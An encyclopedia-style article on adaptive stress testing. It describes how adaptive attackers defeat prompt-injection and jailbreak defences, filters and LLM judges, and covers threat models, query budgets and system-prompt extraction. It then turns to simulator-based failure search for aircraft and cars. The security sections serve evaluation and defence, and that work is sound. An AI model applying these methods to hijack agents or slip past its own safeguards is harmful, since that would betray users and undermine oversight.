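# Adaptive stress testing of AI systems against attackers who respond to defences

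## Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In adaptive stress testing, a tester looks for failures in an AI system by using its response to each test to choose the next one. More commonly, testers run the system on a fixed list of inputs and count the failures. Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars use one version of adaptive testing, and computer-security researchers use another. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which companies now deploy as chatbots and as agents that read mail, run programs and move money.

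### The parts of a test

Testers seldom test a model on its own. A company that offers a chatbot usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation. It may also add input and output filters, tools, and monitoring. The system under test includes the model and all of these additions, and a weakness in any part of it counts.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. If a library's chatbot recommends novels and has been instructed never to give away an ending, a reader who finds a wording that gets the ending out of it has jailbroken it. A prompt injection works if someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email and it prints the word HACKED instead, because a line in one message told it to. Researchers use similarly harmless tests. For example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves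 Second*, attacked one defence by trying to make a model output such a word. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from cases where users override an application's instructions themselves.

A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the attack worked. For HACKED, a one-line program that searches the output is enough. The library's chatbot needs a judge that can understand the reply, because it might only hint at the ending or get it wrong. Responses to harmful requests are even harder to judge, and researchers commonly use another language model to do it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues list ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. A defence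 that runs the judge's own model internally and blocks whatever that model flags is guaranteed a perfect score.

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which means little without its denominator. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 20 attack goals, such as getting the system to print a particular word or forward a particular message. If 10 of the 100 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 10%. If those 10 successes fall on eight different goals, the ASR per goal is 40%.

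### Where the line runs

A test is adaptive if the tester sees the target's responses and uses them to choose the next input. Otherwise it is static, however large or elaborate it is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same distinction, calling a method dynamic if it involves "an iterative search against the target". Using a large language model (LLM) to write the attacks does not by itself make a test adaptive. The report classes as static "a single-pass rewrite by an LLM that never observes the target's response".

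Their own test is static but large. It combines 67 jailbreak techniques into more than 100 million variants, of which they ran 1,500. They dropped weak candidates between stages, so the target's responses decided which attacks went on to the next round. The test is still static because they didn't change any attack in response to the target's answers, but it is about as close to adaptive as a static test can be.

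An attack can have several turns and still be static. Some of the FAR.AI attacks include follow-up messages that stay the same whatever the model replies. An attack is not static if the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, as in Crescendo, a published attack that NIST describes.

A benchmark that its makers regularly update is also static between updates. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, from the security firm Gray Swan, announces a benchmark of attacks on agents that the company plans to update every quarter from new competitions. Although the competitors adapt, a developer who runs the benchmark twice in one quarter gets the same items both times.

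An attack written for a particular defence but never revised is hard to classify as fixed or adaptive. Security researchers have long called it adaptive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified" by an adversary who exploits knowledge of it. Their definition does not mention live feedback. In a recent example, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against explicit rules. On AgentDojo, a widely used simulation of office, travel and banking tasks, Progent cut the mean ASR of prompt injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. A single template, written by hand with Progent in mind, did no better, with an ASR of 2.6%.

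An attack can have knowledge of the defence without feedback from the target, or the reverse. For example, a general-purpose search algorithm may get feedback at every step even though nobody has adjusted it to the defence. A fully adaptive attack has both knowledge and feedback. The Progent template had only knowledge, so its failure does not show what a tester with feedback would have found. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result one small-scale data point on a weak model.

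### Why a fixed set misleads

Suppose a company collects 100 known emails of the HACKED kind and builds a filter that blocks them all, so the ASR is zero. The filter looks for a few phrases that the 100 emails share. An attacker sends one of the emails and then a reworded version, and the filter blocks both. A third wording gets through, and the attacker can then send it to all the company's customers.

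The zero correctly measured how the filter performed against those 100 emails, but it poorly predicted what the next attacker would achieve, because the company had used those emails to build the filter and the attacker wrote the new email in response to it. Narisetty and colleagues write that a static benchmark measures "resistance to a known attack set", but people read it as resistance to attackers.

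Adding more tests of the same sort helps less than one might hope. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. The chance that a million trials will turn up even one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001,$$

so the tester will almost certainly see a system that looks as if it never fails. Estimating an average is easy: draw a few hundred samples and take the mean. An attacker is interested in a maximum, the worst result over every input the attacker is free to choose. A mean over samples can sit a very long way below it.

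A fixed test set also becomes outdated. *AutoDojo* (2026), a system that generates new prompt injections against a given defence, compared defences on the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence in place, so its success rate would be near zero against any defence, even one that did nothing.

A defence's static-to-adaptive gap is its ASR under adaptive attacks minus its ASR under fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. That gap is 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.5 on another small model. An adaptive test depends on how well it searches for attacks, so the gap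 can also be negative. In a few cases, *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks did worse than the fixed one, mostly against weak defences that the fixed attack already beat.

An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, suggests that adaptive attackers' success does not depend on fitting attacks to quirks of particular test items. Staff at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with a British team to test an agent that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. They developed new prompt injections on one random set of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they were not designed for.

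### How researchers learned this on images

People who had worked on image classifiers already knew this. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. The standard attack uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to raise the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

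Researchers proposed many defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten that tried to detect adversarial images, and defeated them all. One detector performed much like the invented filter above. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks aimed at the undefended classifier. When they aimed the same algorithm at the defended version, every attack succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion to the images than before.

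A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which means they disrupted the gradient calculation, by accident or design, so that the standard attack failed. Adversarial images still exist for such a defence, but the attacker needs another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues found a way for each type of obfuscated gradient, for instance by replacing the part of the defence that blocks the calculation with a smooth approximation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for more of the possible random changes, as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole range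 of random changes, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time they wrote. They then picked thirteen recent defences and broke all of them. The designers had often taken an attack that defeated an earlier defence and run it on their own without rethinking it. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore weak evidence on its own that a defence is robust, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried to break it.

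*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences against adversarial images and finds none that is practical, scalable and provably sound at once. According to the paper, adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attack images, has held up best. It scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

When researchers turned to language models, they mostly went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that designers tested their defences on published collections of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or with a generic attack algorithm run on a small compute budget. They judge this "strictly worse" than the practice in image research a decade earlier. When they retested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

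Testers rely on fixed tests partly out of carelessness, but also because a list of last year's jailbreaks is free, while adaptive tests of language models are expensive. On images, an algorithm that needed little computation could outdo any human attacker, so an adaptive test took little more than some thought and some code. Gradient-based attacks are harder to carry out on text. GCG, a well-known attack of this type, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in all, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Skilled people still routinely beat such algorithms, but they are expensive too.

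### Likely failures and hostile opponents

Safety engineers came to adaptive testing through a different problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft might fail. They ran it in a simulator with random disturbances, such as wind or the behaviour of other vehicles. Engineers learn little from finding that a failure is possible in such a simulator, because some failures are unavoidable. An oncoming car, for example, can always swerve into one's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely route to a failure, given a probability model of the disturbances. Their method, adaptive stress testing (AST), uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to steer the simulator towards that route.

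Finding the most likely failure is one of several tasks in this tradition. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also covers the simpler task of finding any failure and the harder task of estimating the total probability of failure.

Likelihood is not as useful a guide in security as it is in aviation, because attackers deliberately search for weak spots, while hazards such as wind occur by chance. A failure rate of one in a billion may reassure an aviation engineer, but if one input in a billion defeats a filter, an attacker who has found that input will send it every time. Testers therefore need to know whether an attacker can find it, and what access and resources that would take. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker available, with no artificial cap on computing power.

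Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary tries hard to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that the system will not misbehave by chance. A low failure rate under random disturbances, however, is not strong evidence that the system will withstand an adversary. Testers in both traditions use each response to guide the next attempt, because failures are too rare to find by chance.

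### What fixed tests are good for

Static tests take fewer resources than adaptive ones, so they can cover more cases. Timm and colleagues chose static tests for this reason. They judged that a live search against the target is practical for a handful of requests, but not for a sweep of many variants over hundreds of harmful requests on several models. Their static sweep still found jailbreaks that worked across most requests in a domain on two of the four companies' flagship models in July 2026.

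Fixed tests also make comparisons fairer. An adaptive test gives each system different inputs, so a gap between two scores may reflect the attacker's luck or persistence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses the same hazards, judges and grading with and without attacks, so any fall in a system's safety score can be attributed to the attacks. Two systems with similar scores on ordinary prompts may differ a good deal in how far their scores fall under attack.

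A developer can also rerun the same list after every change to check that a fixed vulnerability has not returned. This is less useful to outsiders because, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies update hosted models without announcing it, so the same test a month later may be a test of a different system.

Failing a static test proves that a system is vulnerable, because somebody already has an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues call passing one "necessary but not sufficient", and they consider such evaluations of very limited use to anyone who claims that a new defence works. Timm and colleagues agree that passing proves less than failing, but they still based a minimum standard on static attacks because they wanted to know whether companies had put known protections in place. A fixed list of attacks can show this for as long as some flagship models fail it.

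## What a test assumes about the attacker

An adaptive test shows how well a system resists one kind of attacker, which the testers describe in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A finer division helps for language models, because two attackers who can both query the same model may need very different numbers of attempts.

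Carlini's team treats the threat model as part of the defence. If a developer claims only that an assistant resists prompt injection, they can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can trivially refute the claim, for instance by tampering with the model's weights. Once the developer states a threat model, an attack outside it may still be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence.

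### Goal and position

An attacker's minimum goal is to get one harmful answer from a chatbot, using any wording that works. A universal jailbreak has to work on most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are harder to find and more dangerous, so testers who count only these will record fewer successes, but each will matter more. An attacker may still be able to get harmful answers to nearly every request by changing the wording each time, even if no universal jailbreak exists.

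An attacker who hijacks an agent wants it to take some action, and testers have to decide whether an attack counts as a success if the user could notice it. In the public contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, a prompt injection counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, because an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would need that. Their automated attacks only had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task, and Nasr and colleagues applied this easier rule to both the contest and the automated attacks in their main results.

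How a test defines success also matters. In the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), one language model attacks another in 21 simulated jobs, such as answering support tickets. In the support-ticket job, the attacker wins if any drafted reply contains a forbidden referral code, even if the reply is to the attacker's own ticket and no other customer would see it.

Image researchers could limit the attacker precisely, for example by letting each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers of language models are usually allowed to write anything, and that "harmful" has no formal definition. Some successes are therefore meaningless, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed in.

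The attacker's position determines what they control and what they see. A user who tries to jailbreak a chatbot reads the reply and can try again. A third party who plants text in an email controls only that text, and may never find out what the assistant did with it. Tests of prompt injection often let the third party see more than this. Nasr and colleagues' contestants wrote text for an agent to find, then watched its reasoning and actions live. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker controls a single answer in a vendor's questionnaire but still sees every reply. Both tests therefore model an outsider who has a copy of the system to practise on.

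### Access, feedback and knowledge of the defence

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. One kind of black-box attacker sees the model's output scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, and the other sees only the text. More access widens the choice of attacks but does not always raise the attack success rate. Gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, and the team used one against only one of the twelve defences they tested. Testers may not be skilled enough to carry out every attack that a threat model allows.

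Every reply also gives the attacker some information. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate this to the number of queries an attack needs:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one reply gives about what the attacker is trying to find out. For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 6.6 bits, so the attacker needs about 660 queries if each reply gives 0.01 bits, or about 66 if each gives 0.1 bits.

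The formula fits the measurements well, but it cannot be a strict minimum, because a reply that revealed everything the attacker needed would end the search after one query. Across seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw output scores needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who only paraphrased a fixed request gained almost nothing from the extra information. A test that shows the attacker the model's reasoning may therefore overstate the danger to a product that hides it.

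An attacker may also learn only whether each attempt succeeded. It then cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and Nasr and colleagues say the search becomes essentially random. They therefore gave their attacking model the target's full output and had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. When they tested filters, they also gave the attacking model the filter's confidence score, which a company does not have to reveal.

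Jain and colleagues tested how much attacking models benefit from a record of their earlier attempts. On three scenarios, models that could see their previous attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback won 13 of 36 contests. Models that also had 15 attempts but no such record won none. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of feedback, because the second group also couldn't see what they had already tried, which an attacker would remember even without getting a response.

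*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) considers an attacker who gets no signal of success. The system strips commands out of untrusted text before the model answers and never refuses, so the attacker has to work out from the wording of an ordinary answer whether the injection had any effect. For the test, however, Shkolnikov gave the attacking model a grader that judged which attempts had worked. With ten attempts per scenario, the defence held in 26 of 30 scenarios. It also held in 26 of 30 against a white-box attacker who had a replica of the stripping step.

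Shkolnikov calls the result for the output-only attacker conservative, because a real attacker would have no grader. That is convincing for someone who plants text on a web page and never sees the answer, but less so for someone who can read the answer, because anyone can notice without a grader that a summary has turned into a haiku. The experiment also doesn't show how much worse the attacker would have done without the grader.

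An attacker who knows how a defence works can plan around it instead of finding a gap by chance. Nasr and colleagues gave one of their attacking models the methods section of each defence's paper. Full knowledge of a defence called MELON raised another attack's success rate from 76% to 95% on one model. They did not tell their human contestants that there might be defences, though they recommend that companies tell their own testers. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

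### Budget, skill and memory

Shkolnikov's attacker had ten attempts per scenario, Jain and colleagues' had 15, and Nasr and colleagues' search attack had up to 800. More attempts can only increase the number of goals the same attack reaches. Jain and colleagues' attack success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so their result applies to a 15-attempt limit and gives little indication of where the rate would level off.

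An attacker's skill is harder to specify. Human contestants range from experts to people who repeatedly submit the same thing, so their average performance is a poor guide to what the best can do. Attacking models also vary in skill, and in Jain and colleagues' benchmark the strongest won about three times as many contests as the weakest. Some models refuse to write certain attacks, which limits what a test can find. Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for one of their attacks.

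Jain and colleagues' attacker has a memory of every attempt, while the defending model meets each one in a new session, without any record of the others. When they let the defending model keep the conversation, the share of contests won by the same attacker fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell to 14.8% when they also adjusted the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory. The new instructions were evidently worse, and a capable attacker could go back to the old ones, so 31.5% is the better estimate of how often such an attacker would win. This kind of memory doesn't help against an attacker who can open a new session.

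Bans work differently, because a failed attempt can end the attacker's access. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a simple model of an attacker who avoids any query likely to set off a detector and settles for safer ones that reveal less. By Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, that attacker needs more queries. The attackers in the three studies above did not risk being banned.

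### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should not need to be kept secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how this became the accepted view in computer security.

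A system may still have secrets, just as cryptographers publish an algorithm but hide the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to machine learning, provided that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both requirements, even if the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A system prompt is also a poor secret because an attacker can extract it through queries, which was one of the three attacks Kaneko and Baldwin tried.

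Nasr and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs to justify setting no limit on the attacker's computing power, but that is a separate argument. They want to know whether a defence works, regardless of how much computation it takes to break. Encryption does rely on computation being hard, but breaking it would take more computation than any current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection.

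### The objection that real attackers are weaker

Some researchers think this attacker is too strong to be useful. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers get by with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given these defences low priority. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and concluded that research papers are "too generous" to the attacker, for example in how many queries they allow. The companies in the survey generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access.

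*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients, and its operators do not intend them to query it, so a resource-intensive defence against gradient attacks may bring little benefit.

The survey is weaker evidence about chatbots, which anyone may query, because Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. They found that all six kinds of attack they examined are still relevant in practice, and that some versions need only a small budget.

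Lack of access may not hold an attacker back for long, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who cannot calculate gradients but runs much the same search using random changes. Secrets also leak, and attackers share what they find. People post working jailbreaks on social media, and someone who copies one needs no skill, feedback or knowledge of the defence. Once one expert has published an attack, the limits of the typical attacker matter much less. But when Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked about two-thirds of the time on the same model and only 12% of the time on a different one.

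Secrecy may also deter well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model hackers who choose which system to examine for flaws, where only closed systems cost anything to examine. Well-meaning hackers report what they find and usually earn little from it. Malicious ones tend to earn more, so they are more willing to pay that cost. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free.

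Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A developer can act on both points by keeping the design private and testing it as if it were public.

### Worst-case and typical attackers

Much of this disagreement comes from using one test to answer two questions. A worst-case test checks whether any attack within the rules can beat a defence. A test with a typical attacker estimates how much trouble a system is likely to have, given who will attack it and how hard they will try. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so a company deciding where to spend its security budget needs a test with a typical attacker, while a researcher who claims that a new defence works needs a worst-case test. Rando and colleagues similarly ask authors to say whether they are studying a real-world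 vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence which withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. In practice this holds only if the testers searched well for attacks. A defence that fails the worst-case test may still stop most of the attacks it meets. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. An estimate based on typical attackers goes out of date quickly, because a technique that only experts used last year may be freely available now.

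### One email assistant under four threat models

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's email and can forward messages. A filter checks each incoming email before the assistant reads it. The testers set 20 goals. Each goal is to make the assistant forward a particular harmless test message to an outside address, and it counts as reached if any attempt succeeds. The results below are invented.

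| Attacker | Goals reached | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who sends 50 published attack emails per goal and hears nothing back | 0 of 20 | These known emails do not work on this version. |
| A subscriber who practises on their own mailbox, sees everything the assistant does, and makes up to 500 attempts per goal | 13 of 20 | A customer with time to practise can often find an email that hijacks the assistant. |
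| The same subscriber, when the company closes an account after ten blocked emails | 4 of 20 | Bans prevent most of these attacks if attackers cannot easily open new accounts. |
| An expert with the model's weights, the filter's code and a week on a large computer cluster | 20 of 20 | The model and filter do not stop a fully informed attacker. |

The developer cannot conclude from the first result that strangers are unable to hijack the assistant, because a stranger can become a subscriber for the price of a month's service. A subscriber who attacks somebody else's mailbox is still a third party, but now has access to the feedback a user gets. The testers should also send each successful email once to a fresh mailbox, since an email that worked during practice may fail on a victim with different mail and settings.

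The filter is the same in the second and third tests, so the developer cannot credit it with the improvement. The improvement would disappear if the attacker could open fifty accounts. The fourth result gives the company a reason to limit what the assistant can do when the filter fails, for instance by making it ask the user before it forwards anything to an outside address. The company cannot use that result to predict how many customers will be attacked.

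If the expert had reached none of the goals, the developer could have made the strongest of the four claims, that a well-equipped attacker who knew the whole design had tried for a week and failed. Even that would not have proved the assistant secure, because another expert might have succeeded with a different attack.

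## Searching a simulator for the most likely failure

AST favours failures that are likely to happen by chance, whereas the expert in the last of those tests would use any email that worked, however odd it looked. Since Lee and colleagues introduced AST for aircraft, other researchers have applied it to self-driving cars and, with some changes, to language models.

### The parts of a search

Suppose engineers want to test how a self-driving car behaves as it approaches a crosswalk and a pedestrian steps into the road. They build a simulator that moves the scene forward in short time steps. The system under test is the software that drives the car, and the rest of the scene is its environment.

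The disturbances are chance events in the environment, such as the pedestrian speeding up or swerving, or the car's sensors misjudging where the pedestrian is. The engineers supply a probability model of these events, based on data or expert judgement, in which a slight change of pace is common and a leap sideways is rare. They also define a failure set, which here contains every state in which the car hits the pedestrian.

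The search algorithm controls the disturbances. At each step it picks one, and the simulator works out how the car responds. The simulator then reports how probable the disturbance was and whether the scene has reached a failure. Over thousands of runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances lead to a collision and which of those are the most probable. Its goal is

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

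where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance in that state, and $E$ is the failure set. The product is the probability of the whole sequence, because the model assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent. The condition rules out every run that ends safely, however probable it is.

### Rewards and penalties

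A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turned the goal into a sum. The reward at each step is

$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends here in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends here without one}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. Adding the logarithms of probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero and is far below zero for a rare event, so each unlikely disturbance lowers the total.

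The algorithm can learn from the miss distance before it has found any failure. If the vehicle misses the pedestrian by ten metres in one run and by two in the next, the second run scores higher, and the algorithm tries more runs like it.

A small example shows how large the penalty for a safe run has to be. Each path below has three steps. A failure receives no bonus, and a safe run receives a fixed penalty.

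| Path | Step probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Total if the penalty is 50 | Total if the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ends in failure | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.02 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| B, ends in failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.0008 | −7.1 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| Safe | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.3 | −50.3 | −1.3 |

With a penalty of 50, path A scores highest, which is the correct result because it is the more likely of the two failures. Path B scores lower because it contains one very unlikely step, even though its other steps are all more probable than any in path A. With a penalty of 1, the safe path scores highest, and the algorithm would learn to walk the pedestrian safely across the road.

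The penalty has to exceed 3.6 for path A to beat the safe path. If B were the only failure, the penalty would have to exceed 6.8. Testers do not know in advance how unlikely the most likely failure is, so they choose a very large penalty. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses 10,000 in an example where the disturbances push a cart to topple the pole balanced on it.

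If the penalty is only the miss distance, it may be too small for a near miss, and the bonus for failure makes up for this. With a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 50, path A scores 46.1, path B 42.9 and the safe path −1.3. The bonus is the same for a slight bump as for a fatal crash, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it searches only for a more likely one, regardless of severity.

### Testing sealed software

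Many reinforcement learning algorithms require access to the full state of the simulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues its collision-avoidance program as a compiled file, and they could not read the information it stored from earlier steps.

They got round this by having the algorithm choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. If every chance event in the simulator comes from that generator, a list of seeds, one for each step, determines the whole run. The algorithm can return to any point in an earlier run by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point, so it doesn't need access to the software's internal state.

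Lee and colleagues search these lists with Monte Carlo tree search. The start of the scene is the root of a tree, and each seed the algorithm tries at some point in the scene is a branch from that point. In every run, the algorithm starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward of earlier runs from that branch onwards, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has taken that branch. The second term favours branches it has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly. When the algorithm reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the path it took.

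There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm limits how quickly it adds new branches. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, it has tried about 25 seeds at a point in the tree after visiting that point 100 times, so it returns to each seed several times. It also separately records the best complete run, because that run often includes a stretch of random seeds that never entered the tree.

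This arrangement requires little of the software under test, but the simulator must be able to restart at will, repeat a run exactly and report the probability of each disturbance. Seeds also give only crude control, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. The algorithm can draw a new disturbance, but it cannot make a pedestrian walk slightly faster than in the last run.

### Failures that another system avoids

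Engineers who replace one system with another may care most about the situations that only the old one handled well. They could run AST on the new system and replay each failure on the old one, but because the search would not use the old system's behaviour, it might keep finding failures that both systems share.

Differential AST runs two simulators, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds. The algorithm earns the usual rewards for the new system's run. For the old system's run the signs are reversed, so the algorithm loses points if that system also fails and gains more points the further that system stays from failure. The log-likelihoods of both runs count towards the total. Disturbance probabilities depend on the simulator's state, so the same seed may produce different disturbances once the two systems respond differently. The method also suits regression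 testing, in which engineers check an updated system for new faults.

### Aircraft on a collision course

The FAA's program was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The FAA intended ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system then in use. Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

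The disturbances came from the pilots' own flying. A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace gave the probability of each turn, climb or change of speed. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one, and the sensors made no errors.

The algorithm searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near-collision in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs for each encounter, it found one in 25 of 100 encounters. These figures are not accident rates, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then steered the pilots towards it. Purely random simulation, on the same laptop and with the same computing time, found no near-collisions.

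In one of the 18, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to their first instructions. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal of the instruction came too late. The radar-based model gives this encounter a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Because this is a density rather than a probability, it does not give the rate of such events per flight.

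Other near-collisions required a pilot to swerve suddenly towards a passing aircraft. These are probably even rarer in reality than in the model, because the real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and the simulator left those alerts out. Engineers could make ACAS X react earlier to such cases, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings. To judge whether that is worthwhile, they need some idea of how likely each failure is.

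The most useful result came from encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some runs all three received conflicting messages about who should climb and who should descend. All three then followed the same vertical instruction and closed in on one another. The developers already knew of this fault, but finding it showed that the method can find a real design fault without any knowledge of the program's internals.

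To compare ACAS X with TCAS, differential AST searched 2,700 starting positions. It found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of the starting positions. When it searched for near-collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, it found 39, from 22 starting positions. In one of the ACAS X failures, both aircraft were climbing or descending fast towards each other's altitude, and ACAS X warned them too late. It is designed to give later warnings to avoid needless ones.

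ACAS X did better than TCAS, but these results count the failures a guided search found in a fixed number of runs and don't measure risk. The evidence on risk comes from ordinary random simulation. In one set of nearly six million encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, the probability of a near-collision was about 0.00022 with TCAS and 0.00017 with ACAS X. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the AST results were part of the case for certifying it.

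### Cars at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simple driving program approaching a crosswalk. It compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network can make small changes to a pedestrian's acceleration, which gives finer control than choosing random seeds.

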